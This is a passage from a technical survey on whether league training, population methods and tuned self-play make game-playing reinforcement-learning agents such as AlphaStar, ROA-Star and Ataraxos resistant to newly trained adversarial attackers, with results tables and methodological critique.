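A convincing test needs several new attackers, because an attack that works well on one policy may work badly on another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, showed this with attackers that slightly alter what a simulated robot observes. They trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. The strongest 5% against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. In a walking task, a defence called PA-ATLA scored 4,701 against the strongest attacker of one type, while their own method, Advis, scored 2,155. Against another type, PA-ATLA fell to 1,624 and Advis scored 3,190. Testing with only the first type would therefore have favoured PA-ATLA, even though its lowest score across the two types was below that of Advis.

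The attackers should also have different starting points. Tseng and colleagues usually started from an attacker that had already learned the standard exploit against Go programs. When they started from an earlier version that had not learned it, they found a new kind of exploit. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with many agents, trains three attackers with different starting weights and different methods. It reports only the most successful one, and still calls the result a lower bound. Reporting the strongest attack matters because an average over attackers can hide a catastrophic failure.

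Each attacker then needs enough computation. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per agent, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. Testing six methods in one environment took about 8,300 processor-hours. No fixed amount of computation is enough for every policy, so a report should show how the attackers' success changed as they trained. Running the same attack on a policy with a known weakness also helps, because if the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defence is little evidence of robustness.

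The comparison policy should be trained with as much compute as the defended one, including the compute used to train opponents. Otherwise a population may appear to help only because it came with more training. Using the same number of training steps doesn't ensure equal compute. Andam and colleagues gave every method 2 million steps, but PA-ATLA, which also trains an adversary, took almost four times as long as ordinary training.

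Finally, researchers should report how well the policy performs without an attack. In the walking task, the policy with the highest score without an attack, 6,403, scored only 185 under its worst attack. Advis scored 2,155 under its worst attack, but only 4,627 without one. Which policy is better depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm a fall would do.

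## Did league training make game-playing programs hard to exploit?

A developer can also include attackers in training. DeepMind did this on a very large scale for AlphaStar, its program for playing StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, and self-play can get stuck going around them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called their solution league training.

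### Main agents and exploiters

The league had 12 learning agents of three types. All of them started as copies of networks that had been trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and all saved players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their saved copies if it rarely wins | Every time it saves a copy |
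| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | A quarter of the times it saves a copy |

DeepMind intended to use the main agents, one per race, so they had to beat everyone. A main exploiter only had to beat the current main agents, while a league exploiter looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. An exploiter could therefore rely on a trick that would fail against most competent players. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help someone practise by exposing their flaws.

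At intervals, each agent saves a frozen copy of itself, which joins the league as a new player. A main exploiter does this once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after about a day if it hasn't. It then starts again, which makes it more likely to find a new weakness than to refine an old exploit. In 44 days, the agents saved almost 900 players.

A main agent spends 35% of its games on self-play and half on saved players. The remaining 15% go to old main exploiters and to earlier main agents that it has forgotten how to beat. A matchmaking rule chooses among the saved players. It gives agent A the opponent B with probability

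P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ over C of f(P[A beats C])

where C runs over all the candidates. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that A loses to, and a larger p favours them more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. The table shows how each rule would divide games among four saved players, with p = 2.

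| How often A beats the player | Equal chances | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 76% | 21% |

If opponents were drawn with equal probability from 900 players, an agent would meet any particular exploiter about once in 900 games, and losing every time would barely lower its overall win rate. The (1 − x)^p rule keeps matching the agent against that exploiter until it learns to win. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as an approximation to improving the agent's worst result instead of its average, but that worst result covers only players the league has already found.

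### Average strength and worst-case results

To find out what the exploiters contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with one race on one map.

| League | Main agent's rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The rating measures average strength against a fixed set of test agents. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised it by 284 points, which in the paper's rating model means the stronger agent would win about three quarters of its games against the weaker one. Relative population performance is closer to a worst-case measure. It is the expected result when two populations play each other, each using an equilibrium mixture of its players, so a population does badly if the other contains players that exploit it.

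So exploiters improved the league's average strength, and its resistance to exploitation much more. But the last column measures a mixture of players from the whole league, including exploiters, whereas DeepMind entered single main agents in its tests against people. The column also covers only weaknesses that the rival population's players can exploit, and nobody trained a new attacker for the comparison.

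Another experiment shows that agents with similar ratings can differ greatly in how well they play against their own past versions. A main agent trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, while one that split its games evenly between self-play and the matchmaking rule reached 1,540. However, the self-play agent's lowest win rate against its past versions averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the other agent. Playing all past versions with equal probability prevented forgetting nearly as well, at 69%, but produced a much weaker agent, with a rating of 1,143.

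Much of the league's variety came from human games. Training penalized agents for straying from human play and sometimes rewarded main agents for following an opening from a human game. Without any human data, the rating fell from 1,540 to 149. The exploiters were regularly reset to the imitation network, which gave them a broad set of human strategies to start from but only a limited time to develop them.

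In the full league, later main agents consistently beat earlier ones. Vinyals and colleagues also counted three-way cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. This is good evidence that the main agents weren't just cycling through strategies that beat one another, but it can't show how they would do against a strategy the league never found.

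### AlphaStar's rating and its weaknesses

The final agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. They reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure whether someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. They had deliberately made that difficult, and they stopped an earlier round of tests when players identified AlphaStar's account. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

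Some opponents found weaknesses in AlphaStar without knowing they were playing a program. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, studied the game recordings DeepMind released and found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player sneaks gun turrets into or beside the opponent's base early in the game. Huang and colleagues attribute these losses to poor scouting, because AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, describe another game, in which a human player hid a worker on AlphaStar's side of the map. AlphaStar ignored the worker and lost to an attack by workers and defensive structures.

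People beat the main agents with a cannon rush even though DeepMind had tested for that strategy. Its researchers had trained 17 agents to follow particular human strategies, including a cannon rush, and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better against these agents as training went on.

Vinyals and colleagues also took the main exploiters' declining success over time as a sign of robustness. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained their own copy of AlphaStar, but they argue that the exploiters were no longer good enough to find the weaknesses that remained. A main exploiter restarts every day or so, while the main agent never does, so each new exploiter begins further behind. Either explanation could produce the same scores within a league, but the losses to people suggest that Huang and colleagues are at least partly right.

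### Building better exploiters

The problem gets worse with less computing power. Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce the league for Zerg players only, using a system that processed data about one fiftieth as fast as AlphaStar's. Their exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and within five days almost every agent in the league was building the same few types of unit.

The TStarBot-X team responded by starting some exploiters from networks that were already trained. One new type began from one of six networks, each trained to imitate players who favoured a particular unit or strategy. Other exploiters continued from an earlier exploiter instead of starting again. The resulting league used a much wider range of units, and its main agent lost only one game in short series against three strong amateurs. The team also left out league exploiters because they suspected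 that the same amount of extra self-play would help the main agent about as much, but they didn't test this.

Training against a strong exploiter can also create a new weakness. For a while, TStarBot-X's main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its own base, even if the agent had seen no sign of aircraft. It had learned to do this to counter a strong exploiter in the league at the time, which opened with a wall and then attacked from the air. Any other opponent could have built a wall to make the agent waste resources.

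Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, made two changes in their program, ROA-Star. First, they gave most exploiters a goal. They collected 193 build orders (lists of what a player builds and when) from human games. Half the time, a restarting exploiter received a build order that the main agent was bad at carrying out, and so had probably explored too little. Another 30% of the time, it received one that the main agent often won with, and started from a copy of the main agent. The rest of the time, it had no set goal, as in AlphaStar. Each exploiter kept its build order until its next restart, so it had time to learn one plan properly.

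The other change was meant to help agents work out what their opponents were doing. Huang and colleagues trained a network on human games to predict the hidden parts of an opponent's army and base from the visible parts. The agents used its output when choosing actions and earned a reward when scouting improved its predictions.

ROA-Star's developers compared it with their copy of AlphaStar after each had trained for 10 days on the same hardware. Each main agent played 100 games against every player in both leagues.

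| Main agent | Average win rate | Lowest win rate against any player |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The average win rate rose by 14 percentage points, and the lowest by 43. At least one player in the two leagues beat the copy of AlphaStar almost every time, which the average does not show. The result is strong evidence that directing exploiters and improving scouting help against a wide range of opponents. But the opponents all came from the two leagues and stayed fixed, so the test was not an adaptive attack. The copy had also trained for much less time than DeepMind's AlphaStar, and with only one race.

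After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professional players each played it 20 times, in two sets of ten games a week apart. They could study recordings between games, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different ways of finding a weakness. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the other two. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, who was then the second-ranked Protoss professional, and won one and lost one.

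This was a much better test than anonymous games because the players could learn, and they did. ROA-Star led all three early on, but then its win rate fell. It must have lost more than half of its later games against the two players who tied with it. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it continuously, which is fair for 20 games, but the downward trend makes the next 20 hard to predict.

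### Capture the Flag and OpenAI Five

Two other well-known programs used simpler training and also faced people looking for weaknesses. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag. Every agent tried to win against the others, and the population had no exploiters, which are agents trained to find a particular agent's flaws. Matchmaking favoured teammates and opponents of similar skill, so that the result of a game was uncertain and the agents could learn from it.

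Jaderberg and colleagues then let two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, play repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, so the agents still won more than two thirds. This was an adaptive attack, though a small one. Even if a winning plan exists, two people may lack the speed and accuracy to carry it out. The agents took about 258 milliseconds to react when an opponent appeared, compared with 559 for people.

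OpenAI Five, which played the five-against-five game Dota 2, had even less variety in its opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which the system played its current self in 80% of games and past versions in the other 20%. Training used no separate population and no exploiters. Some of the variety came from changing the game, for example by randomizing the characters on each team. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions under rules that limited teams to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

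OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those games, the win rate would still be about 99%.

The result is impressive for a program that had trained almost entirely against itself, and it shows that a program can beat nearly everyone without league training. But the result is again an average. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. If a single team had found a reliable way to win, the program's overall win rate would still have been high because of its games against the other 3,192. A better measure of exploitability would be how often the most successful team won once it had settled on a strategy. Four days also gave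 challengers little time to develop one.

The three training methods can't be ranked from these tests because the games, the opponents, the computing power and the time people had to practise all differed.

### Searching for situations where an agent fails

People can try only so many strategies, so Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) automated part of the search with a method called MADRID, described in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They applied it to TiZero, which was the strongest known agent for simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days through self-play and a hand-designed series of tasks, but not in a league with exploiters.

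MADRID searches for starting positions instead of training an opponent. It uses 51 reference policies, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. For each one, it divides the pitch into 160 areas and looks for the worst position for TiZero with the ball in each area:

1. Take a stored position and slightly move the players and the ball.
2. From the new position, let the reference policy play against TiZero, and let TiZero play against itself. A goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0.
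3. Subtract TiZero's result from the reference policy's result. If the difference is larger than the one stored for that area, keep the new position.

TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies from random positions. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a reference policy that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. In about 70%, the reference policy scored against TiZero within 128 steps (a full match lasts 3,000).

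The mistakes were often basic. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and in some positions it shot into its own goal. It always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker who ran slowly could get past three defenders and score.

Some of these weaknesses would be easier to exploit than others. MADRID can place the players anywhere, but a real opponent would have to steer the match into a bad position for TiZero, which may be difficult. Running slowly requires no setup, so it could be useful in an ordinary match. To test this, someone would have to train an opponent to exploit these weaknesses from the kick-off.

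### Have later leagues survived a new attacker?

Recent work gives some support to training with exploiters. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), a group of agents has to share a resource fairly while a free-rider tries to take more. The agents can contest its claims, but this wastes some of the resource. Some groups trained against an adversary that always claims the resource, and others trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters, using a form of PSRO. The paper then measured how well a best-responding free-rider could do against each group, so lower scores are better. An unprotected group would score 6. Groups trained against the fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24, depending on how wasteful contests were, and groups trained against the pool scored between 1.20 and 1.51.

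This is the right kind of test, because the attacker responds to the finished policy. But the pool differed from the fixed adversary in size, variety and how its members learned, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. The scores are also averages over several training runs, which could hide a bad one.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) used a league to train a poker agent that remembers earlier hands and adjusts to its opponent's mistakes. The agent trained against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider selection of older versions and deliberately flawed players. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand against flawed players, including types it had never met. This was roughly twice as much as an agent trained with the league alone won. It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy.

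Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks Rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy but is easy to exploit. An agent that adjusts to its opponent may create a new weakness, because an attacker could play badly at first to make the agent adjust and then exploit the adjustment. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure performance against opponents that adapt.

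The clearest and least encouraging direct attack on a league-trained agent comes from the Street Fighter tests that Ding describes. A newly trained opponent won 94% of its games against the top-rated agent from league training, on each side of the screen. People could also beat some of the agents fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks. Ding concludes that league training and PSRO can help robustness, based on a comparison with the single-player model that the population methods started from. The methods may improve on that model, but an agent that loses 94% of its games to a new attacker isn't robust in any practical sense.

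None of these projects reports a league-trained agent that withstood a well-resourced adaptive attack. AlphaStar had the largest league, but its main exploiters trained for only about a day before starting again, roughly 2% of a main agent's 44 days. An attack using 5% of the victim's training computation, about the share that was enough against a defended Go program, would have required training one new attacker for about two days on the hardware used for a main agent. Vinyals and colleagues report no such attack on the final agents.

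## Do larger populations reduce exploitability, and are they worth the computation?

The most direct tests of population size come from small games, because attacking a finished policy takes much less computation there than in StarCraft. The question came from Gleave and colleagues, whose adversaries beat simulated robots trained by self-play.

Each of those robots had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen past versions of its opponent. Training an adversary took 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

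In the running game, the adversary won 86% of the time from the floor, while an ordinary opponent that tried to block the runner won 47%. Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by always reporting the same typical position for it. Without seeing its opponent, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary opponent. So the adversary had been winning because its posture produced observations that the runner's network handled badly, not because it got in the way. Presumably the network handled them badly because none of the runner's earlier opponents had lain on the floor like that.

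Gleave and colleagues first tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary opponent. Training against both opponents worked better, though the ordinary opponent's win rate still rose from just under half to 57%. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, and they also beat the original runner.

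The mixed retraining already used a population of two, and it failed. Gleave and colleagues still found it encouraging that the new adversaries had to trip the runner instead of just confusing it. As a next step, they proposed a form of population-based training in which new opponents are continually added to the pool and each agent trains against a fixed opponent for a long time before switching to another.

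### Laser Tag and Simple Push

Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler version, in which all the opponents are present from the start and keep learning, on two small games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles, gain a point for hitting each other with a beam, and lose a point when hit. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. The aggressor does well when it is close to the target and the defender is far away.

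Simple Push was at first too simple to attack. The adversaries succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let each player send its opponent one of 50 tokens. The tokens don't affect the game, and a perfect player would ignore them, but an adversary could use them to confuse its victim.

All the policies, including the attackers, learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO). This standard method raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. Czempin and Gleave used five victims for each kind of training and three attackers per victim. The victims trained for 25 million steps and the attackers for up to 50 million.

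Against self-play victims in Laser Tag, the attackers' average score rose above zero in fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60% of the victim's own training. Training victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents delayed this, and larger populations generally delayed it longer. With 80 opponents, the attackers needed almost twice as long as against self-play victims. The results were noisy, and the additional benefit shrank as the population grew.

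The results were different in Simple Push. After 25 million steps, an attacker scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as the aggressor's own training partner had. Against aggressors trained with a population, the attacker did only about as well as an ordinary opponent. But there was no visible difference between populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push has only a few high-level strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. They also think a little variety in training may be enough to stop the tokens from confusing a policy. They expect the number of opponents a defender needs to depend more on how many strategies a game has than on how many situations can arise in it. This fits the spinning-top theory of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which the critical population size varies from game to game. But two games are too few to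 establish a rule, and it is hard to count the strategies in a new game before training on it.

### Who pays more, the defender or the attacker?

Population-trained victims took longer to beat, but the attackers eventually beat them on average in both games. In Simple Push, the attackers needed at least as many steps as the victim had trained for, and even after twice as many they won by only a small margin.

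The larger population also greatly increased the computation needed for the defence. Every opponent trains for as long as the victim, so training with 80 opponents takes 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion. An attacker that used its full 50 million steps would use less than 2.5% of that. Against self-play, the average attacker needed more than half as many steps as the victim took to train. The larger population therefore reduced the attacker's computation as a share of the defender's total.

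Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable. A company may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play against its policy, in which case the absolute number of steps matters more than the ratio. Many defenders also have far more computing power than their attackers. The extra computation can also be small. They describe self-play in Simple Push as training with a population of one, so moving to two opponents means training three policies instead of two. This is a good case for a population of two in Simple Push, but a weaker one for 80 in Laser Tag, where the defender uses 81 times as much computation to slow the attacker down by a factor of less than two.

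Czempin and Gleave also argue that a defender with spare computing power may have no better use for it than training a population, since self-play usually gains nothing from more training once it has converged. That may be true, but they didn't train a self-play agent for 2 billion steps to check. Their results also suggest another use for the computing power. In Laser Tag, self-play produced victims of very uneven quality, and some were hard to attack. A developer could train several self-play agents, attack each one, and keep the one that holds out longest. Czempin and Gleave didn't compare this with a population trained using the same total computation.

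The attackers' average score against self-play victims also fell after about 20 million steps, so by the end of the experiment these victims looked more robust than population-trained ones. Czempin and Gleave attribute the decline to unstable training on the attacker's side, which seems right. The late scores are therefore a poor measure of the victims' robustness, since a real attacker could save copies during training and use the best one.

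Czempin and Gleave trained their attackers with the same learning algorithm as the training opponents. They expected this to help the defence, because an adversary that learns in a similar way should resemble an opponent the policy has already faced. A different kind of attack could succeed where theirs struggled, as they acknowledge. They also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different as possible. Their opponents differed only in random seed, so the experiment doesn't test this.

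### Five games with exact answers

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so Rudolph and colleagues built tools to compute the exact value in five games that are large for such calculations. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe on 3×3 boards, where neither player sees the other's pieces. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn. Information states are the different things a player might know when choosing a move. Each of the five games has between 6 million and 27 million of them, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, the usual test for new population methods.

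They compared seven learning algorithms. PSRO represented the double oracle family, and neural fictitious self-play, which learns a best response to the average of its own past play, represented fictitious play. Three others were generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, as PPO does. These three used self-play with no population.

For each algorithm in each game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds. The 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps each and took more than 345,000 processor-hours in total.

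The policy-gradient methods were the least exploitable overall, with roughly similar results to one another. Neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly much more exploitable. In ordinary Dark Hex, some of its runs found an exact equilibrium, while others with the same settings did not.

Rudolph and colleagues also checked whether PSRO had just needed longer to train each new policy. The table's exploitability columns show the level that the best tenth of settings reached, where 1 is the worst possible. The last column shows the average score of magnetic mirror descent, a self-play method, against PSRO.

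| Game | PSRO, 125 to 8,000 training games per policy | PSRO, 2,500 to 160,000 training games per policy | Self-play method's score against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

Training each policy for longer made PSRO worse, probably because a fixed computation budget then produces fewer policies, and a mixture of a few policies is easy to exploit in a game that rewards unpredictability. PSRO has to divide its computation between the number of opponents and their quality, and the budget here was too small for both.

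Even perfect opponents might not have been enough. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play with exact best responses, which removes any error from reinforcement learning. After 512 rounds it had solved ordinary Dark Hex, but its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in the other three board games. An improved form of counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for solving poker, was below 0.002 in all of them after the same number of rounds. It doesn't collect best responses. It adjusts each decision according to how much better the other moves would have done. (The comparison didn't include double oracle, which may need fewer rounds than fictitious play.)

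### How self-play can avoid going in circles

These results are surprising because self-play is supposed to cycle in games with hidden information. The explanation starts with magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a method for both finding equilibria and training neural networks. At each step, the new policy is

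argmax over π of { E[q(a)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t) }

Here q(a) is how well action a does against the current opponent, and the expectation is over the actions that π chooses. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, π_t, and the step size η sets how far it may move. The unusual middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed policy ρ, the "magnet", with strength α. The magnet is usually the policy that picks every action with equal probability.

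One update in rock-paper-scissors shows what the magnet does. Suppose a policy plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, which gives it an exploitability of 0.25. Against a copy of itself, Paper earns 0.25 on average, Rock 0 and Scissors −0.25. An update with η = 1 and no magnet moves probability from Scissors to Paper, giving 49% Rock, 32% Paper and 19% Scissors. Exploitability rises to 0.30 because the policy still plays a lot of Rock and now plays less Scissors, the only move that beats an opponent who always plays Paper.

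With a magnet of strength α = 1, the same update gives 41% Rock, 33% Paper and 26% Scissors, and exploitability falls to 0.155. The policy has still learned that Paper is good, but it hasn't stopped playing Scissors.

Over many updates, the outcome depends on the balance between the step size and the magnet. The next table gives the calculated change in the policy's distance from the uniform mix at each update, when the policy is already close to that mix.

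| Step size η | Strength of magnet α | Change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +15% |
| 1 | 0.1 | +5% |
| 1 | 1 | −42% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8% |

Without the magnet, the policy spirals outwards and ends up cycling. A weak magnet can prevent this only if the steps are small. Sokota and colleagues proved a general version of this result for games in which each player makes a single choice. If both players update this way and η is at most α divided by the square of the largest payoff, their policies approach a fixed point exponentially fast.

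That fixed point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better moves but sometimes choose worse ones. In rock-paper-scissors it is also the Nash equilibrium, because both are uniform. In other games the magnet does some harm. For instance, the first player in ordinary 3×3 Dark Hex has a sure win, but a strong pull towards random moves would make that player lose some games. A learner can start with a strong magnet and large steps for fast progress, then reduce both.

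The magnet serves some of the same purpose as a hall of fame by keeping the learner from abandoning its own replies. Unlike the guarantees for PSRO and fictitious play, the magnet's guarantee covers the latest policy, which a developer would normally deploy. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, so the evidence for them is experimental.

PPO already limits the size of its updates, and it usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictability and acts much like a uniform magnet. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO would work just as well with the right settings. The best entropy coefficients in their tests were between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular libraries set the coefficient to 0.01 or less by default, which suits tasks with no opponent.

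This may explain why self-play had looked so poor. In Sokota and colleagues' own 2022 test, PPO's exploitability, measured with trained attackers, was 1.00 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.90 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Neural fictitious self-play scored 0.59 and 0.78, and magnetic mirror descent scored 0.20 and 0.15. Once Rudolph and colleagues had tuned PPO properly, it did about as well as magnetic mirror descent. When a paper compares its population method with untuned self-play, any advantage it finds may come mostly from a bad entropy setting in the self-play baseline.

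### The case for newer population methods

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are quite similar, and they tested only the original PSRO, not its dozens of variants. They stopped every run at 10 million steps, when preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms were still improving. They searched for settings near the usual defaults, so they may have missed better ones further away. Because they had predicted that PSRO would do badly, they published every tuning run so that readers could judge whether they had tested it fairly.

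The PSRO implementation tested also used a different kind of learning algorithm from the winning methods. It trained each new policy with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and normally picks the one with the highest estimate, while the winning methods all used policy gradients. Some of PSRO's disadvantage may therefore come from its learning algorithm, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of keeping a population.

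Newer versions of PSRO might also do better. Yao and colleagues' diversity bonus cut exploitability in Leduc poker by about 40%, but the same cut would still leave PSRO well behind in these games. In Abrupt Dark Hex, it would bring the better settings down from 0.75 to about 0.45, compared with roughly 0.20 for magnetic mirror descent. (The 0.20 comes from a trained attacker, so the true value may be higher.) The percentage might not carry over from one game to another, and the only way to find out is to run the newer methods on the larger games. Rudolph and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that its exact measurements came from much smaller games, the largest with about 25,000 information states.

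For now, tuned self-play looks like the better first choice in games of this kind, and a population should have to outperform it using the same amount of computation.

### Larger games, human opponents

Self-play without a population has since done well in much larger games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used it to build Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. Training started with large updates and a strong pull towards randomness, and reduced both over time. Ataraxos also searches ahead while it plays. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, while an earlier industrial project had spent millions on Stratego without overtaking the best human players.

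Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program wouldn't adapt, and earned $100 for every win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether training for large games requires a special method for choosing opponents. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory on a grid, see only the area around their own cells, and try to capture each other's base. Their program trained only against its current self, for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. An earlier program by Straka and Schmid trained with a population of opponents and recordings of human games, and reached only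 the top 25. But the newer program also had a far faster simulator, so its success doesn't show that the population was useless.

The program played using an average of the network's weights over the course of training, which worked consistently better than using the latest weights. So keeping some information from earlier in training still helped, even though training never reused an old opponent.

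These results show that a population isn't necessary for superhuman play. They are weaker evidence about exploitability, because a trained attacker can find weaknesses that people don't. The magnet and the entropy bonus reduce cycling, but they might not have helped Gleave and colleagues' runner, which failed because its network responded badly to an opponent lying on the floor. A policy may have learned a balanced strategy against opponents like itself and still respond badly to behavior it never encountered in training.

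### Population methods against trained attackers

Ding measured exploitability by training attackers in a set of video games, which allows a more direct comparison. In six of them, including Pong, Boxing and Tennis, Ding compared PSRO with basic self-play, in which each side in turn learns to beat the other. All the methods trained for 50,000 games. Attackers won less against PSRO than against basic self-play in four of the six and more in the other two, Pong and Double Dunk. Fictitious self-play, which trains against a uniform mix of all past opponents, improved on basic self-play in only three.

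Ding's Nash-DQN doesn't keep a population, but it was the hardest of the six methods to exploit in every game except SlimeVolley, a simple form of volleyball. It estimates the value of every pair of moves the two players could make at a given moment, then solves that small game for its equilibrium. Ding also tried training an exploiter alongside it to look for weaknesses. This produced the best result of all in SlimeVolley but made the agent easier to exploit in the other five games.

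The Nash-DQN scores call for some caution because its attackers scored below zero in five of the six games. A perfect attacker can always at least break even in a symmetric game, so those attackers had missed the best response. The scores show only that the agents were hard to exploit with the attackers' algorithm and amount of training. Ding then trained attackers for five times as long on five of the games, and most of the agents were still hard to exploit.

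In Street Fighter, no method withstood new attackers trained with PPO until they stopped improving. The table gives separate figures for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

| Training method | Keeps a population | Training steps, in millions | Best rating | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player training against the game's own AI | No | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Both sides learn independently | No | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
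| Same, with one side learning more slowly | No | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | Yes | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | Yes | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | Yes | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training and PSRO improved on the single-player agent, but the two methods that trained both sides without a population improved on it by about as much. Averaged over both sides of the screen, attackers won 93.5% against independent learning, 94% against the league and 92.5% against PSRO. With three random seeds and uncertainties of up to five percentage points, these differences are little evidence that any of the three methods is better than the others. Any small protection the agents gained seems to have come from facing an opponent that learns, which independent learning also provides.

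A test in which every attacker wins nearly every game also ranks defences poorly. An attacker might need ten times as much training to beat one agent as another, yet both agents would get the same score. Reporting how much training the attackers needed, as Czempin and Gleave did, could reveal a benefit that these figures don't show. As measured, the league's extra 600 million steps added 600 rating points on the left side of the screen but gave no clear protection from a new attacker.

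## Why did repeated attack and defence fail to protect Go programs?

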